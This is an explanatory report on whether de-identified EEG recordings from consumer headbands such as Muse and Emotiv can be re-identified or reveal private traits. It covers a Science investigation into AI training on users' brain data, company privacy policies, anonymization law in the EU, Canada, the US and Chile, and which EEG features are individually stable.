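# Can anonymized EEG recordings from consumer wearables be re-identified or reveal private traits?

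## What did the investigation find, and what does a consumer EEG recording contain?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger made the first human recordings in the 1920s, and hospitals still use EEG to diagnose epilepsy and study sleep. Since the 2010s, EEG has also been a consumer product. Companies sell headbands, headsets and earbuds that record it while the wearer sleeps, meditates or works, and an app turns the signal into a sleep report or a focus score.

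The companies often keep the recordings, and some now train AI on them. They usually answer privacy complaints by saying that the data no longer has a name on it. How much that protects users depends on what else is in the recording and what someone with other data and good software could do with it.

### The *Science* investigation

In November 2026, *Science* published a year-long investigation into what makers of consumer EEG wearables do with the recordings. Its reporters worked with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network. Several outlets summarized the article, and their accounts agree on the main points. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, consumer neurotechnology companies have accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG. Several of them are using it to build "brain foundation models", which their privacy policies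 did not at first spell out.

A brain foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on many people's brain recordings and then adapts to particular tasks. 許 (2026) explains in *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* that it differs from a chatbot because it learns recurring patterns in electrical signals instead of text. In one medical use, the startup Piramidal worked with the Cleveland Clinic to build a seizure detector from more than four million hours of EEG, and the detector caught 90% of seizures in early research.

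The best-documented consumer case is Interaxon, the Toronto company that makes Muse, a headband for sleep and meditation. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, reports that Interaxon trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings after removing names and email addresses. Interaxon did not tell users in its privacy policy that their recordings might train AI. It added this only after the reporters asked, when it had already trained the model. Bradbury notes that removing the influence of individuals' data from a trained model is extremely difficult, so the change came too late to give those users much of a choice. Models of this kind may learn to recognize seizures, but *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's can.

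Fifty thousand hours is a small part of what Interaxon has recorded. On Muse's *Our story* web page, the company reports more than 500,000 members and more than a billion minutes of EEG, or about 16.7 million hours. The training set is roughly 0.3% of that, equivalent to about 6,000 full nights of sleep.

Interaxon had also been open about its interest in AI. On a web page about past studies, Muse told users that its research team had trained AI algorithms on EEG from its sleep headband, the Muse S. But a reader could take that page to be about study participants. It is a poor substitute for telling every customer, in the document that governs their data, that their own sleep recordings might be used to train a model.

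*Science* also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data, and Tech Times UK and Bradbury give the same figures. Only six companies said explicitly that they would not sell users' brain data. The other 51 have not ruled it out in writing, though they do not necessarily sell it. More than two-thirds allow the data to pass to any company that buys them. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had none, so about a quarter of the companies had published no privacy terms for the recordings. *Safeguarding Brain Data*, an earlier report for the Neurorights Foundation (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), found that 29 of 30 companies appeared to have access to their customers' neural data.

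### What the companies say

Interaxon's chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, conceded the point about disclosure, saying, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." In its defense on identity, the company reportedly said it removed names and email addresses before training. Both are direct identifiers, data that can name or reach a person on its own. Data without them is called "de-identified", the term in Interaxon's revised policy, even if someone could still find the person. Nothing in the press accounts contradicts the company's claim, but it leaves open whether the remaining data could identify someone.

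Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells EEG headsets, has gone much further, training a "Large Brain model" on recordings from users of its high-end devices, 許 reports. Under pressure from the investigation, it changed its terms and now needs users to opt in before it trains models on their de-identified data. The fullest statement of its position predates that change. Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from July of that year, states that EEG data, on its own, "does not and cannot identify you", so the company does not count the data as personal information.

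According to Emotiv's policy, when someone opens an account, the company creates a number called the OwnerID and files the person's recordings under it. It stores their name and email address in the account under a separate EmotivID. Only the account links the two IDs. If the user deletes the account, Emotiv destroys the link but may keep the recordings for research and to improve its services.

This data is pseudonymized, meaning that a code replaces the name and whoever holds the key can restore it. Emotiv uses that term in its policy, but elsewhere it has used several others. On the help page *How is my data stored and used?*, Emotiv describes users taking part "anonymously" in research through an "anonymized version" of their EEG. In *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, it describes a long investment in ways to "de-identify all EEG data". On its home page, it promises storage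 "under a non-identifying reference". These terms all seem to refer to the same code number, though a customer could easily read them as different levels of protection.

Emotiv also describes itself as subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and lists the submission of EEG data as one of the occasions on which it collects protected health information, which it defines as "individually identifiable". This conflicts with the policy's position that EEG data does not identify a person "on its own", unless a recording stops being identifiable once its link to the account is removed. No privacy policy can settle whether it does, because that depends on the signal.

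In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv over its use of neural data from the Insight, a wireless headset, according to Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025). The user was Guido Girardi, a senator. News Arena India reports that Emotiv had kept his data for research under its anonymization provisions.

Other makers' policies vary. Elemind, which sells a sleep headband, says in *Account Deletion* that it keeps some data after an account is deleted, including sleep scores and the user's gender, weight and height. It calls this data "non-identifiable". Neurable collects raw EEG and reserves the right to share de-identified or anonymized data with third parties. The earbud maker NextSense also relies on anonymization, but according to its *How we keep your data safe* (2025), sharing is off by default and the company promises not to sell or share data without explicit consent.

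Neurosity's device produces 2,000 raw data points a second, but the company does not save the brainwaves. According to Neurosity's *What are snapshots?*, it stores one timestamped calm or focus score between 0 and 1 each second, and only if the user has switched logging on. Neurosity therefore changes the data itself, while the other companies mostly change how the data is labeled.

### What EEG measures

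When large groups of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, receive signals at the same time, their currents add up to a voltage that an electrode on the scalp can detect. This voltage is typically some tens of millionths of a volt. The skull and scalp blur it, so each electrode picks up the summed activity of a broad patch of cortex rather than single cells. EEG follows changes over milliseconds, while methods based on blood flow lag by seconds.

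The raw recording is a wavy line for each electrode. To make sense of it, researchers usually work out how strong the signal is at each frequency, which gives a power spectrum. By convention they divide the spectrum into five bands, with edges that vary a little from one laboratory to another:

- Delta, below about 4 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), dominates deep sleep.
- Theta, about 4 to 8 Hz, is common in drowsiness and light sleep.
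- Alpha, about 8 to 13 Hz, grows stronger when a relaxed person closes their eyes.
- Beta, about 13 to 30 Hz, accompanies alert activity.
- Gamma, above about 30 Hz, overlaps heavily with electrical noise from muscles.

Much of what the apps show comes from these bands. AIR Lab's *Muse 2*, a tutorial from a laboratory at the IT University of Copenhagen, lets students use either the raw signal from the headband or the five bands already computed. The choice also matters for privacy, because a few band strengths per second hold far less detail than the raw waveform, and a company that keeps the waveform can compute something new from it later.

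### Four dry electrodes at home

A Muse 2 headband has four electrodes, while a laboratory cap usually has 20 to 64 spread over the whole head. Tec de Monterrey's *Muse 2 Headband Specifications* lists the four as AF7 and AF8, which rest on the forehead, and TP9 and TP10, which sit behind the ears. The letters stand for regions of the head, and odd numbers are on the left and even ones on the right. The headband samples each electrode 256 times a second at a depth of 12 bits, so every sample has one of 4,096 possible values. An eight-hour overnight recording contains about 29 million samples across the four electrodes.

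That is a lot of data from very few places. No electrode sits on the top of the head or on the back, where the alpha rhythm is strongest. Having few channels also makes it harder to remove signals such as blinks. With 64 electrodes, an analyst can compare how a blink and a brain rhythm spread over the scalp and subtract the blink, but four electrodes provide much less to compare.

The contact with the skin is also worse than in a laboratory, where a technician applies gel or salt water to conduct the signal from skin to metal. Muse describes its sensors as dry, meaning they press directly against the skin. Without gel or salt water, the electrical resistance is higher and changes whenever the band shifts, causing slow drifts and sudden jumps in the signal. Dry contacts also pick up more interference from mains wiring. The forehead and the area behind the ears are close to the muscles of the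 eyes, face and jaw, whose signals can be several times larger than the brain's. At home, nobody checks the fit or asks the wearer to lie still.

A few comfortable electrodes can still record real brain activity. *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes* (Bennett, 2026) compared a headband with six soft textile electrodes against a commercial system with wet sponge electrodes on ten healthy people. The headband performed comparably to the wet system in capturing both the change in alpha when people opened and closed their eyes and the brain's response to an unusual sound or image in a run of ordinary ones. However, these are among the most robust effects in EEG, and the study tested for them with standard tasks in a small group. The result therefore gives little idea of how much fine individual detail a headband would capture during a restless night at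 home.

So a result from a 64-electrode cap does not necessarily apply to a Muse. Tech Times UK makes this point about the studies that reporters have cited against Interaxon, saying that research on clinical EEG has highlighted re-identification risks but does not establish that the same risks apply to Muse recordings. The caution is fair, but it is not evidence that Muse recordings are safe. The proper test is to try the attack on recordings from such headsets.

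### What travels with the signal

Consumer recordings rarely contain only EEG. Interaxon added an optical pulse sensor with the Muse 2 in 2018, and its 2025 model, the Muse S Athena, also shines near-infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen in the brain. AIR Lab lists an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a temperature sensor among the raw outputs. Exported files hold still more data, and the *Muse EEG Subconscious Decisions Dataset* has columns for head movement, each sensor's contact quality, battery level, and events such as blinks and jaw clenches.

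Some of these extras are sensitive in their own right. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a guide from a European neuroscience network, explains that UNESCO counts heart rate as "indirect neural data" when someone uses it to infer a mental state. Others are indirect identifiers, meaning data that narrows down who someone is when combined with other data. The companies' own pages show what several of them collect or keep:

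| Data | Company | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account code | Emotiv | Files recordings under it and may keep them after the account closes |
| Age, gender, handedness, education, country of residence and of birth | Emotiv | Collects them but does not count them as personal information |
| Movement | Emotiv | Treats motion-sensor output as part of "EEG Data" |
| Gender, weight, height, time zone | Elemind | Keeps them after the user deletes the account |
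| Length and frequency of sessions | Neurable | Collects them alongside raw EEG |
| Time of each measurement | Neurosity | Stores it with the score if logging is on |
| Pulse | Muse | Measures it on every headband since the Muse 2 |

Emotiv's list also includes the number of languages a person speaks and their musical ability. When someone takes part in an experiment, Emotiv files these details under the same OwnerID as the brain recording, and its policy allows it to keep both after the account is gone. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they could identify a person even if the EEG in the record were pure noise. For example, there cannot be many left-handed 61-year-old women who live in Iceland, were born in Peru, speak five languages and own an Emotiv headset.

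A headset's serial number, if it stays in the file, links all the recordings from that headset, which usually means one person. Timestamps are precise, marked to the millisecond in the Muse 2 exports shown by Tec de Monterrey. Over months, they show someone's bedtimes, late nights and changes of time zone. Anyone who knows a few of those dates from another source can compare them with the recordings.

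According to press accounts, Interaxon removed names and email addresses from its 50,000 hours of recordings. It is unclear from these accounts whether device numbers, timestamps, ages or pulse readings stayed with the recordings.

### Three claims in one defense

"The data is anonymized" sounds like a single statement. It bundles together at least three, and research can test each of them separately.

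One claim is that **nobody can match the recordings**. Matching means deciding that two recordings come from the same person, without necessarily knowing who that is. If the claim is true, two nights from one sleeper look no more alike than nights from two strangers once the codes are removed. A fair test has to compare different sessions, with the headset taken off and put back on in between. Otherwise the software may only be detecting how the headset sat that evening.

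**Re-identification** means tying a recording to a name. Doing this from the brain signal requires a reliable match and a reference recording from a known person. Emotiv's arrangement could allow this if a user deletes their account and the company destroys the link to their old recordings but keeps the recordings. If that person later buys a new headset and registers under their own name, the company will have a named reference recording. It could then use that recording to find the old ones, if matching works well enough. Nothing suggests that Emotiv has done this, but the promise that the data "cannot" identify anyone holds only if such matching is impossible. The search would be much harder among a company's hundreds of thousands of users than among twenty people. The accompanying data could also reveal a name without the brain signal.

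Trait inference, which is estimating something like age or illness from a recording, works without a name or a match to a known person. No company says outright that its recordings reveal nothing private, but the idea that a recording is harmless without a name comes close. The companies' own products make that claim hard to defend. Interaxon's customers buy its headband to learn something about themselves from the signal. In a press release on Business Wire, the company introduced Alpha Peak, a score for cognitive performance, with a warning about decline in old age. It has also done research on estimating age from EEG.

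## What must be true before brain recordings count as anonymous?

Privacy law covers personal data but not anonymous data. A company that holds personal data usually has to tell people what it does with their data, have a legal ground for doing it, and in many cases delete the data when they ask. Once the data is anonymous, the company can generally keep it forever, sell it or train a model on it. That is why Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the purpose of de-identification legal rather than technical.

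Deleting names and email addresses de-identifies the data, but the waveform and other details left in the file may still identify the wearer. Countries differ on how much of this risk they accept and on whether it matters that the company itself could re-identify the wearer.

### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information as personal data if it relates to a person whom someone has identified or could identify. Under that definition, a person can be identified by more than a name, including by factors specific to their physical, physiological or mental identity. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the EU, and a spokesperson for Emotiv told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the company follows the regulation.

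The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how it interprets this definition in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft update to a 2014 opinion. The board adopted version 1.0 for public consultation on July 7, 2026, and comments closed on October 30, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026). The final text may differ, and courts can disagree with the regulators' interpretation even once the guidelines are final.

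The board first asks whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. A brain recording relates to the person it was taken from, so whether it counts as anonymous depends on whether that person can be identified.

Under the EDPB's definition, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, an advertising company may never learn anyone's name but recognize the same device across several websites and choose ads for its owner. The board counts those owners as identified or identifiable. This definition is broader than re-identification, which involves finding the person's name. If a headset maker could recognize a returning customer from her brain signal and show her a different offer, it would have identified her even if she had registered under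 a nickname with a throwaway email address.

The company does not have to prove that identification is impossible. It has to show that the likelihood is "insignificant in reality", given the means "reasonably likely to be used". The EU's Court of Justice lets a company disregard a method that is impossible, that would take disproportionate time, money and labor, or that the law prohibits. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly:

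- A method counts even if the recipient lacks the skill for it, as long as the recipient could easily hire someone who has it.
- The board warns against relying on a lack of motive, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- A legal ban helps only if it works in practice. Weak enforcement or a history of break-ins can defeat the assumption that people will obey.
- A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical measures but cannot replace them.
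- Companies have to allow for foreseeable technology, and the board expects AI agents to make these attacks quicker and cheaper.

The hardest part of re-identifying an EEG recording is probably getting another recording whose owner is known, since software can compare the two on an ordinary computer. A headset company has a database full of such recordings, while a stranger who finds a leaked file would struggle to obtain one.

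digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary that otherwise welcomes the draft, objects that the board's list of possible attackers is too long. It runs from neighbors and rogue employees to foreign intelligence agencies, and the commentary argues that a test meant to depend on context could slide into planning for the worst case. It also complains that the board gives no timetable for checking old datasets again. Those are real problems for a small hospital that wants to share data. They matter less for a headset maker that trains its own model, because the party best placed to identify its users is the company itself.

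### Isolating a record and singling out a person

The EDPB proposes three technical checks: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data counts as anonymous if it passes all three. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

No Record Isolation means that the data contains no unique combination of values relating to a single person. Raw EEG fails this test because no two nights produce the same millions of samples. If uniqueness alone decided anonymity, no raw brain recording could be anonymous, however poor the signal.

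Under the board's draft, the uniqueness of a record does not settle whether the data is anonymous. The regulators' 2014 opinion nearly equated isolating a record with singling out a person, but the board now separates the two. An isolated record is unique within the dataset, and it singles someone out only if it leads to that person. PPC Land recounts the board's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous if nothing in the answers points to a particular moviegoer.

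According to the lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026), a match doesn't have to be certain to identify someone, but it must be reliable enough to justify treating one person differently. A speculative guess generally does not identify anyone, and neither does a search that returns several candidates with no good way to choose between them.

A night of EEG is anonymous, like the cinema survey, if it contains nothing stable about the sleeper. But if a person's brain leaves a recognizable pattern every night, a second recording of that person can be used to identify the first.

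No Linkage requires that nobody could connect a record to another record of the same person elsewhere. The EDPB suggests that records of patients' physiological states might pass if many patients have similar values and the state is likely to vary over time. EEG varies from second to second and between sleep and waking, but records could still be linked if some feature specific to the person stays constant. Only experiments can establish whether such a feature exists.

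An inference violates No Inference only if it is "specific and meaningful". It has to concern an identified or identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data in question rather than on general knowledge. The board describes a test for that dependence, in which the same anonymization process, A, is run on the original dataset, D, and on a copy, D′, that lacks one person's records. If someone can learn just as much about that person from A(D′) as from A(D), the knowledge comes from the population and not from that person's data.

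For example, suppose a company learns from thousands of recordings how older people's sleep differs, then uses this to estimate a new customer's age. That estimate is personal data about the new customer, but it does not make the old recordings personal data. The criterion also offers less protection than a user might expect. In Europe, a recording that shows signs of epilepsy can still be legally anonymous if nobody can work out whose it is, because the inference is not about an identifiable person.

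Inferred traits can also help identify someone. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company removes the names from location tracks, but each track still shows where its owner sleeps and works, and those addresses identify the person. Similarly, an age or sex estimated from a brain recording could help narrow down whose recording it is, though far less than a home address would.

The draft requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person in the dataset. If a few people remain identifiable and the company handles all the records together, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. A low average risk across Interaxon's 50,000 hours of recordings would therefore not be enough if even one sleeper could be identified by their unusual brain rhythms.

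### Coded recordings and the company that holds the key

Most of these companies replace names with a code, and in 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on coded data in a case about a failed bank, Banco Popular Español. After the bank collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The agency collected their comments and replaced their names with random codes. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The SRB then sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which its privacy statement had not mentioned.

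The EU's data protection supervisor objected, a lower court sided with the SRB, and the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on September 4, 2025. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarizes the reasoning. Personal opinions relate to the people who hold them, and coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who lacks the key. But when an organization collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, so the SRB had that duty even though Deloitte saw only codes.

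The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling still matters for private companies because that regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymization in the same way.

A headset company might hope that this ruling turns coded recordings into anonymous ones. It can do so for somebody else, but rarely for the company that holds the key. The outcome depends on who uses the recordings and for whom:

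| What happens to the coded recordings | Whose ability to identify counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its own model and keeps the user accounts | The company's | Personal data |
| A contractor trains the model on the company's instructions | The company's | Personal data for both |
| An independent laboratory receives them without the key | The laboratory's | Possibly anonymous for the laboratory, still personal for the company |
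| The user closes the account and the company destroys the link | The company's | Depends on the signal and on what else is in the record |

Interaxon reportedly trained its own model. If it kept the original recordings under its users' accounts at the time, removing names from the training copy would not have made that copy anonymous for Interaxon. Even dropping the code would have changed little. The raw signal is so detailed that searching the account copy for a few seconds of the training copy would find the identical stretch and identify the customer. This requires no knowledge of what makes a brain distinctive, just as finding a duplicate photo doesn't require recognizing the face in it.

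The EDPB does not always require a company to delete the originals. Technical barriers could in principle make that search unrealistic, but the company would have to show that they do so even for the company itself.

The independent laboratory is in a better position, but its data can become personal again. If the laboratory is reasonably likely to pass the recordings to a recipient who may be able to identify people, the board would treat the data as personal for the transfer, for that recipient and, indirectly, for the laboratory. The headset company would still have to tell its users about the laboratory from the start.

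The hardest case is when a company destroys the link between a recording and its user, as Emotiv does when a user closes an account. The personal details stored with the recording might alone be enough to single out the user. If Emotiv removed them, its claim that the data is anonymous would depend on whether anyone could match the brain signal to a later recording that names the user. The EDPB notes that data can become personal again when identification gets easier, and that the company is then accountable for it.

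Under the draft, companies should not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable. Fritz and Pfleger point out that "pseudonymised" will often be the correct word. By that standard, the phrase "anonymized version" on Emotiv's help page is wrong, because the recording it describes still carries the code of a live account.

European lawmakers may still change the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing parts of the SRB ruling into the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB opposed the change (Stephenson Harwood, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). In October 2026, the member states agreed on their own position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization (White, *EU member states finalize Digital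 Omnibus negotiating stance*). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition remained in force.

### Canada

Interaxon is based in Toronto, where the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how businesses use personal information. PIPEDA dates from 2000 and covers information about "an identifiable individual" without defining anonymization. The usual test comes from *Gordon v. Canada*, a 2008 case in which the Federal Court held that information is personal if there is a serious possibility that someone could identify an individual from it, alone or combined with other available information. The court agreed that Health Canada could withhold each patient's province from a journalist who had requested its database of adverse drug reactions.

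If a patient's province can make a record identifiable, removing names and email addresses is clearly not enough by itself. A court would also consider what else Interaxon left in the recordings and what information was available to link them to people. If the training data was still personal, PIPEDA would ordinarily have required the company to tell users about the new purpose and get their consent before training the model. No court or regulator has decided whether the Muse recordings were still personal.

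Canada's Bill C-27 would have replaced PIPEDA and treated information as anonymized only if a company had changed it irreversibly so that nobody could identify the person by any means. Information that still carried some risk of identification would have counted as de-identified. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the government has since promised a new one.

Quebec already has stricter rules, with a much more explicit test than PIPEDA's, for companies that do business there, including those that sell headbands. Under its private-sector privacy law, information is anonymized only if it is reasonably foreseeable at all times that the information can never again be used to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A regulation in force since May 2024 requires companies to analyze whether someone could isolate a person in the data, connect datasets about the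 same person, or infer personal information, which closely resemble the EDPB's three checks. The remaining risk need not be zero, but it must be very low.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 2012 privacy report, the FTC set three conditions for regarding a company's data as de-identified. The company must take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular consumer, computer or other device. It must publicly promise not to re-identify the data, and its contracts must forbid anyone who receives the data from doing so.

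Meeting the FTC's test takes more than deleting names. Because the test mentions devices, leaving a headset's serial number in the file would be a serious problem. But the FTC is more lenient than the European regulators in letting a company keep both identifiable and de-identified data, as long as it stores them separately. The FTC also makes public promises and contracts part of its definition, while the EDPB treats contracts only as support for technical measures.

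The 2012 report is only guidance, but the ban on deception is law. In 2022, FTC staff warned that claims of anonymization are often deceptive because researchers have often re-identified supposedly anonymous data. Emotiv's claim that EEG alone cannot identify anyone is a factual statement that could mislead customers if it is wrong.

The health privacy law HIPAA usually does not protect brain recordings from consumer wearables. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that sells a headband directly to customers is none of these. If a hospital used the same headband to treat a patient, HIPAA would cover the recording. Emotiv describes itself as subject to HIPAA, but that does not mean the law covers every recording an ordinary customer makes.

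HIPAA's standard is still a useful comparison. A hospital can de-identify records either by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small or by removing 18 kinds of identifiers. These include names, email addresses, device serial numbers, all dates more precise than a year, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. The list does not mention EEG, but its last category, any other unique identifying characteristic, might cover brain signals if they proved distinctive enough. A company that removed only names and email addresses would fall far short of the list.

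Several states have passed laws on neural data since 2024. Colorado was first, adding neural data to the sensitive data covered by its privacy act in August 2024. Companies need consent to process sensitive data, but Colorado's definition covers biological data, including neural data, only when a company uses it or intends to use it to identify someone. A headset maker that never tries to identify its users can argue that the rule on neural data does not apply to it, although the state's ordinary rules on personal data still would.

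Since January 2025, California law has treated information from measuring a person's central or peripheral nervous system as sensitive, and consumers can restrict some uses of it. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology in October 2025. Connecticut's protection took effect in July 2026 and covers only data from the central nervous system, which includes EEG.

California, Colorado and Connecticut all exempt de-identified data from their protections for brain data, so those protections don't help users much if the data qualifies. The conditions closely follow the FTC's. The data must not reasonably allow anyone to infer information about a particular person or otherwise link it to them, and the company has to make the same promises as under the FTC's conditions. The exemption applies only if the company meets the full legal definition, and removing names from a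 file does not automatically meet it.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

Chile's Supreme Court heard the best-known case in which a headset maker, Emotiv, used anonymization as a defense. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, the senator who brought the case, had set up his Insight headset with an account in Emotiv's cloud. According to a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), *Rol N° 105.065-2023 Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), he used the free license, so he could record his brain data but not export it.

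Girardi sued in 2022. He argued that Emotiv had not obtained informed consent, did not let users delete their data and had not taken proper care of it, according to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling*. Emotiv answered that users had signed consent forms and that it would anonymize the data before any research or analysis, as Context reports. It argued that anonymized data becomes statistical data, which Chilean law let it keep and use.

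The court ruled for Girardi on August 9, 2023, without deciding whether anyone could trace a recording to him once his name was removed. It rejected Emotiv's anonymization argument because removing a name afterward does not make up for missing consent. Chile's law on scientific research involving humans requires participants to agree expressly in advance, and the court did not accept that agreeing to a product's terms counts as agreeing to research.

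The court held that storing the data had violated Girardi's rights to mental integrity and privacy and ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. It also sent the headset to the authorities for review. In 2024, Chile's public health authority concluded that the headset fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices.

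The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties and the judges heard no experimental evidence on whether EEG identifies people. But their reasoning does apply to Interaxon. If users never agreed to AI training, a court that followed that reasoning could find a violation even if the recordings were perfectly anonymous before they were used for training.

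Chile has since defined anonymization in a new data protection law, scheduled to take effect on December 1, 2026. The process must be irreversible, and the data must be impossible to associate with a particular person because the company has destroyed the connecting information. Emotiv's deletion of the link between an account and its recordings would meet this definition only if nothing else connected the recordings to the person.

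## What in a brain recording is particular to one person?

Engineers have spent more than twenty years looking for individual patterns in EEG, mostly in the hope of replacing passwords. *Brain Signal for Secure EEG Biometric Authentication* (de Ataide, Vetrekar and colleagues, 2026) covers 263 papers. In the early studies, people performed mental tasks and researchers computed simple features from the signal. Since 2020, the field has shifted toward neural networks that learn the features themselves. Both a login system and an attack on anonymized recordings need a pattern that differs between people and comes back each time the same person puts on a headset.

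### Rhythms that differ between people

The easiest individual feature to see is the alpha peak, the top of the hump that the alpha rhythm makes in the power spectrum. Its frequency varies from person to person, and might be 9.2 Hz in one and 10.8 Hz in another. *Single‐trial log transformation is optimal in frequency analysis of resting EEG alpha* reports that opening the eyes shrinks the hump a great deal but shifts its frequency much less, and cites earlier evidence that the peak is stable over months.

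The alpha peak does shift from moment to moment. In *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Alpha Peak Frequency along the Posterior-to-Anterior Cortical Plane*, Balaji, Schnitzler and Lange (2026) tracked it second by second with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain currents, and found that it varied more toward the front of the head. Estimates can also become unstable when the hump is not sharply defined, according to *Normative age-related changes in resting-state EEG alpha power and theta/alpha ratio*. Both problems make the alpha peak harder to measure with electrodes on the forehead.

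Underneath the humps, EEG power falls as frequency rises. On logarithmic axes the fall is close to a straight line:

log P(f) = b − χ · log f

P(f) is the power at frequency f, b is the height of the line (the offset) and χ is its steepness (the exponent). With an exponent of 1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and with an exponent of 2, it cuts the power to a quarter. *EEG Fingerprints under Naturalistic Viewing Using a Portable Device* reports that in earlier research, the offset and exponent together distinguished people better than other commonly used EEG features.

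Headbands worn all night can also record sleep spindles, which are bursts of roughly 11 to 16 Hz that last about half a second to two seconds and occur mostly in light sleep. People differ in how many spindles they have and in how fast and strong the spindles are, and these differences tend to persist from night to night. The slower spindles are strongest toward the front of the head, so a headband is better placed to record them than the alpha rhythm at the back.

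The way signals at different electrodes vary together is also partly individual. Software can measure how consistently a rhythm stays synchronized between each pair of electrodes. *EEG temporal–spatial transformer for person identification* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network with one part for patterns over time and another for relations between electrodes. When the network was trained on people at rest and tested on the same people moving or imagining movement, either part alone identified the person correctly in about 70 to 75% of recording windows, and the two together did so in 96%.

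A Muse records far less of this information because its four electrodes form only six pairs, compared with 2,016 pairs for 64 electrodes. Coupling may also be less stable over time. *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* (Uudeberg, Päeske and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month study of 15 older people in which coherence, a common measure of coupling, was the least stable of the measures compared.

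In their own experiment, Uudeberg and colleagues recorded nine healthy men about once a month for a year, always in the morning, before breakfast, lying down with their eyes closed. Each man's values clustered around his own average. But on any one measure at the electrode they examined most closely, only 14 to 16 of the 36 pairs of men differed by a statistically significant amount. One man's alpha power varied more over the year than the men's averages differed from each other. A single measure therefore can't identify a person the way a fingerprint can, and matching systems combine dozens or hundreds of measures.

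Researchers usually express stability as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means everyone gets the same result every time. Ziogas, Ruch and colleagues (2026), in *Test-retest reliability analysis of resting-state EEG measures*, found 0.84 for alpha power in 36 children and 0.86 in 90 adults. Results are less consistent for delta and gamma, the slowest and fastest bands. *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* compared recordings made about three weeks apart and found values of 0.84 to 0.97 for theta, alpha and beta power, but 0.30 to 0.87 for delta and gamma, depending on where on the head they were measured.

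The scores in Uudeberg and colleagues' study are higher still, but they describe the average of all twelve recordings. The alpha score is at least 0.96 at all 30 electrodes. The standard conversion to a single recording reduces the lowest alpha score to about 0.69. The lowest gamma score, at an electrode near the right temple, drops from 0.76 to about 0.2.

### Brain, skull, muscle and headset

The lower reliability near the temple probably has little to do with the brain. Uudeberg and colleagues suspect it comes from faint, constant tension in the forehead and temple muscles, which produces signals in the same frequency range as beta and gamma. Gamma was less reliable at 13 electrodes around the edge of the head, including the area behind the forehead. Muse's four electrodes all sit near that edge.

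An EEG recording mixes several sources, and some of them follow a person around better than others:

| Source | Effect on the recording | Does it return on another day? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain rhythms | Produce the alpha peak, the spindles and much of the slope | Mostly, but sleepiness, stress and caffeine change them |
| Skull and scalp | Weaken and blur the signal, depending on their thickness and shape | Yes |
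| Eyes and muscles | Add slow waves from blinks and fast noise from the face and jaw | Partly, if the person has habits such as clenching |
| Electrode position and contact | Change which patch of cortex each electrode picks up and how much noise gets in | Mostly not |
| Headset electronics | Add noise and filter the signal | Yes, while the person keeps the same headset |
| Mains wiring | Adds a hum at 50 or 60 Hz | Only in similar surroundings |

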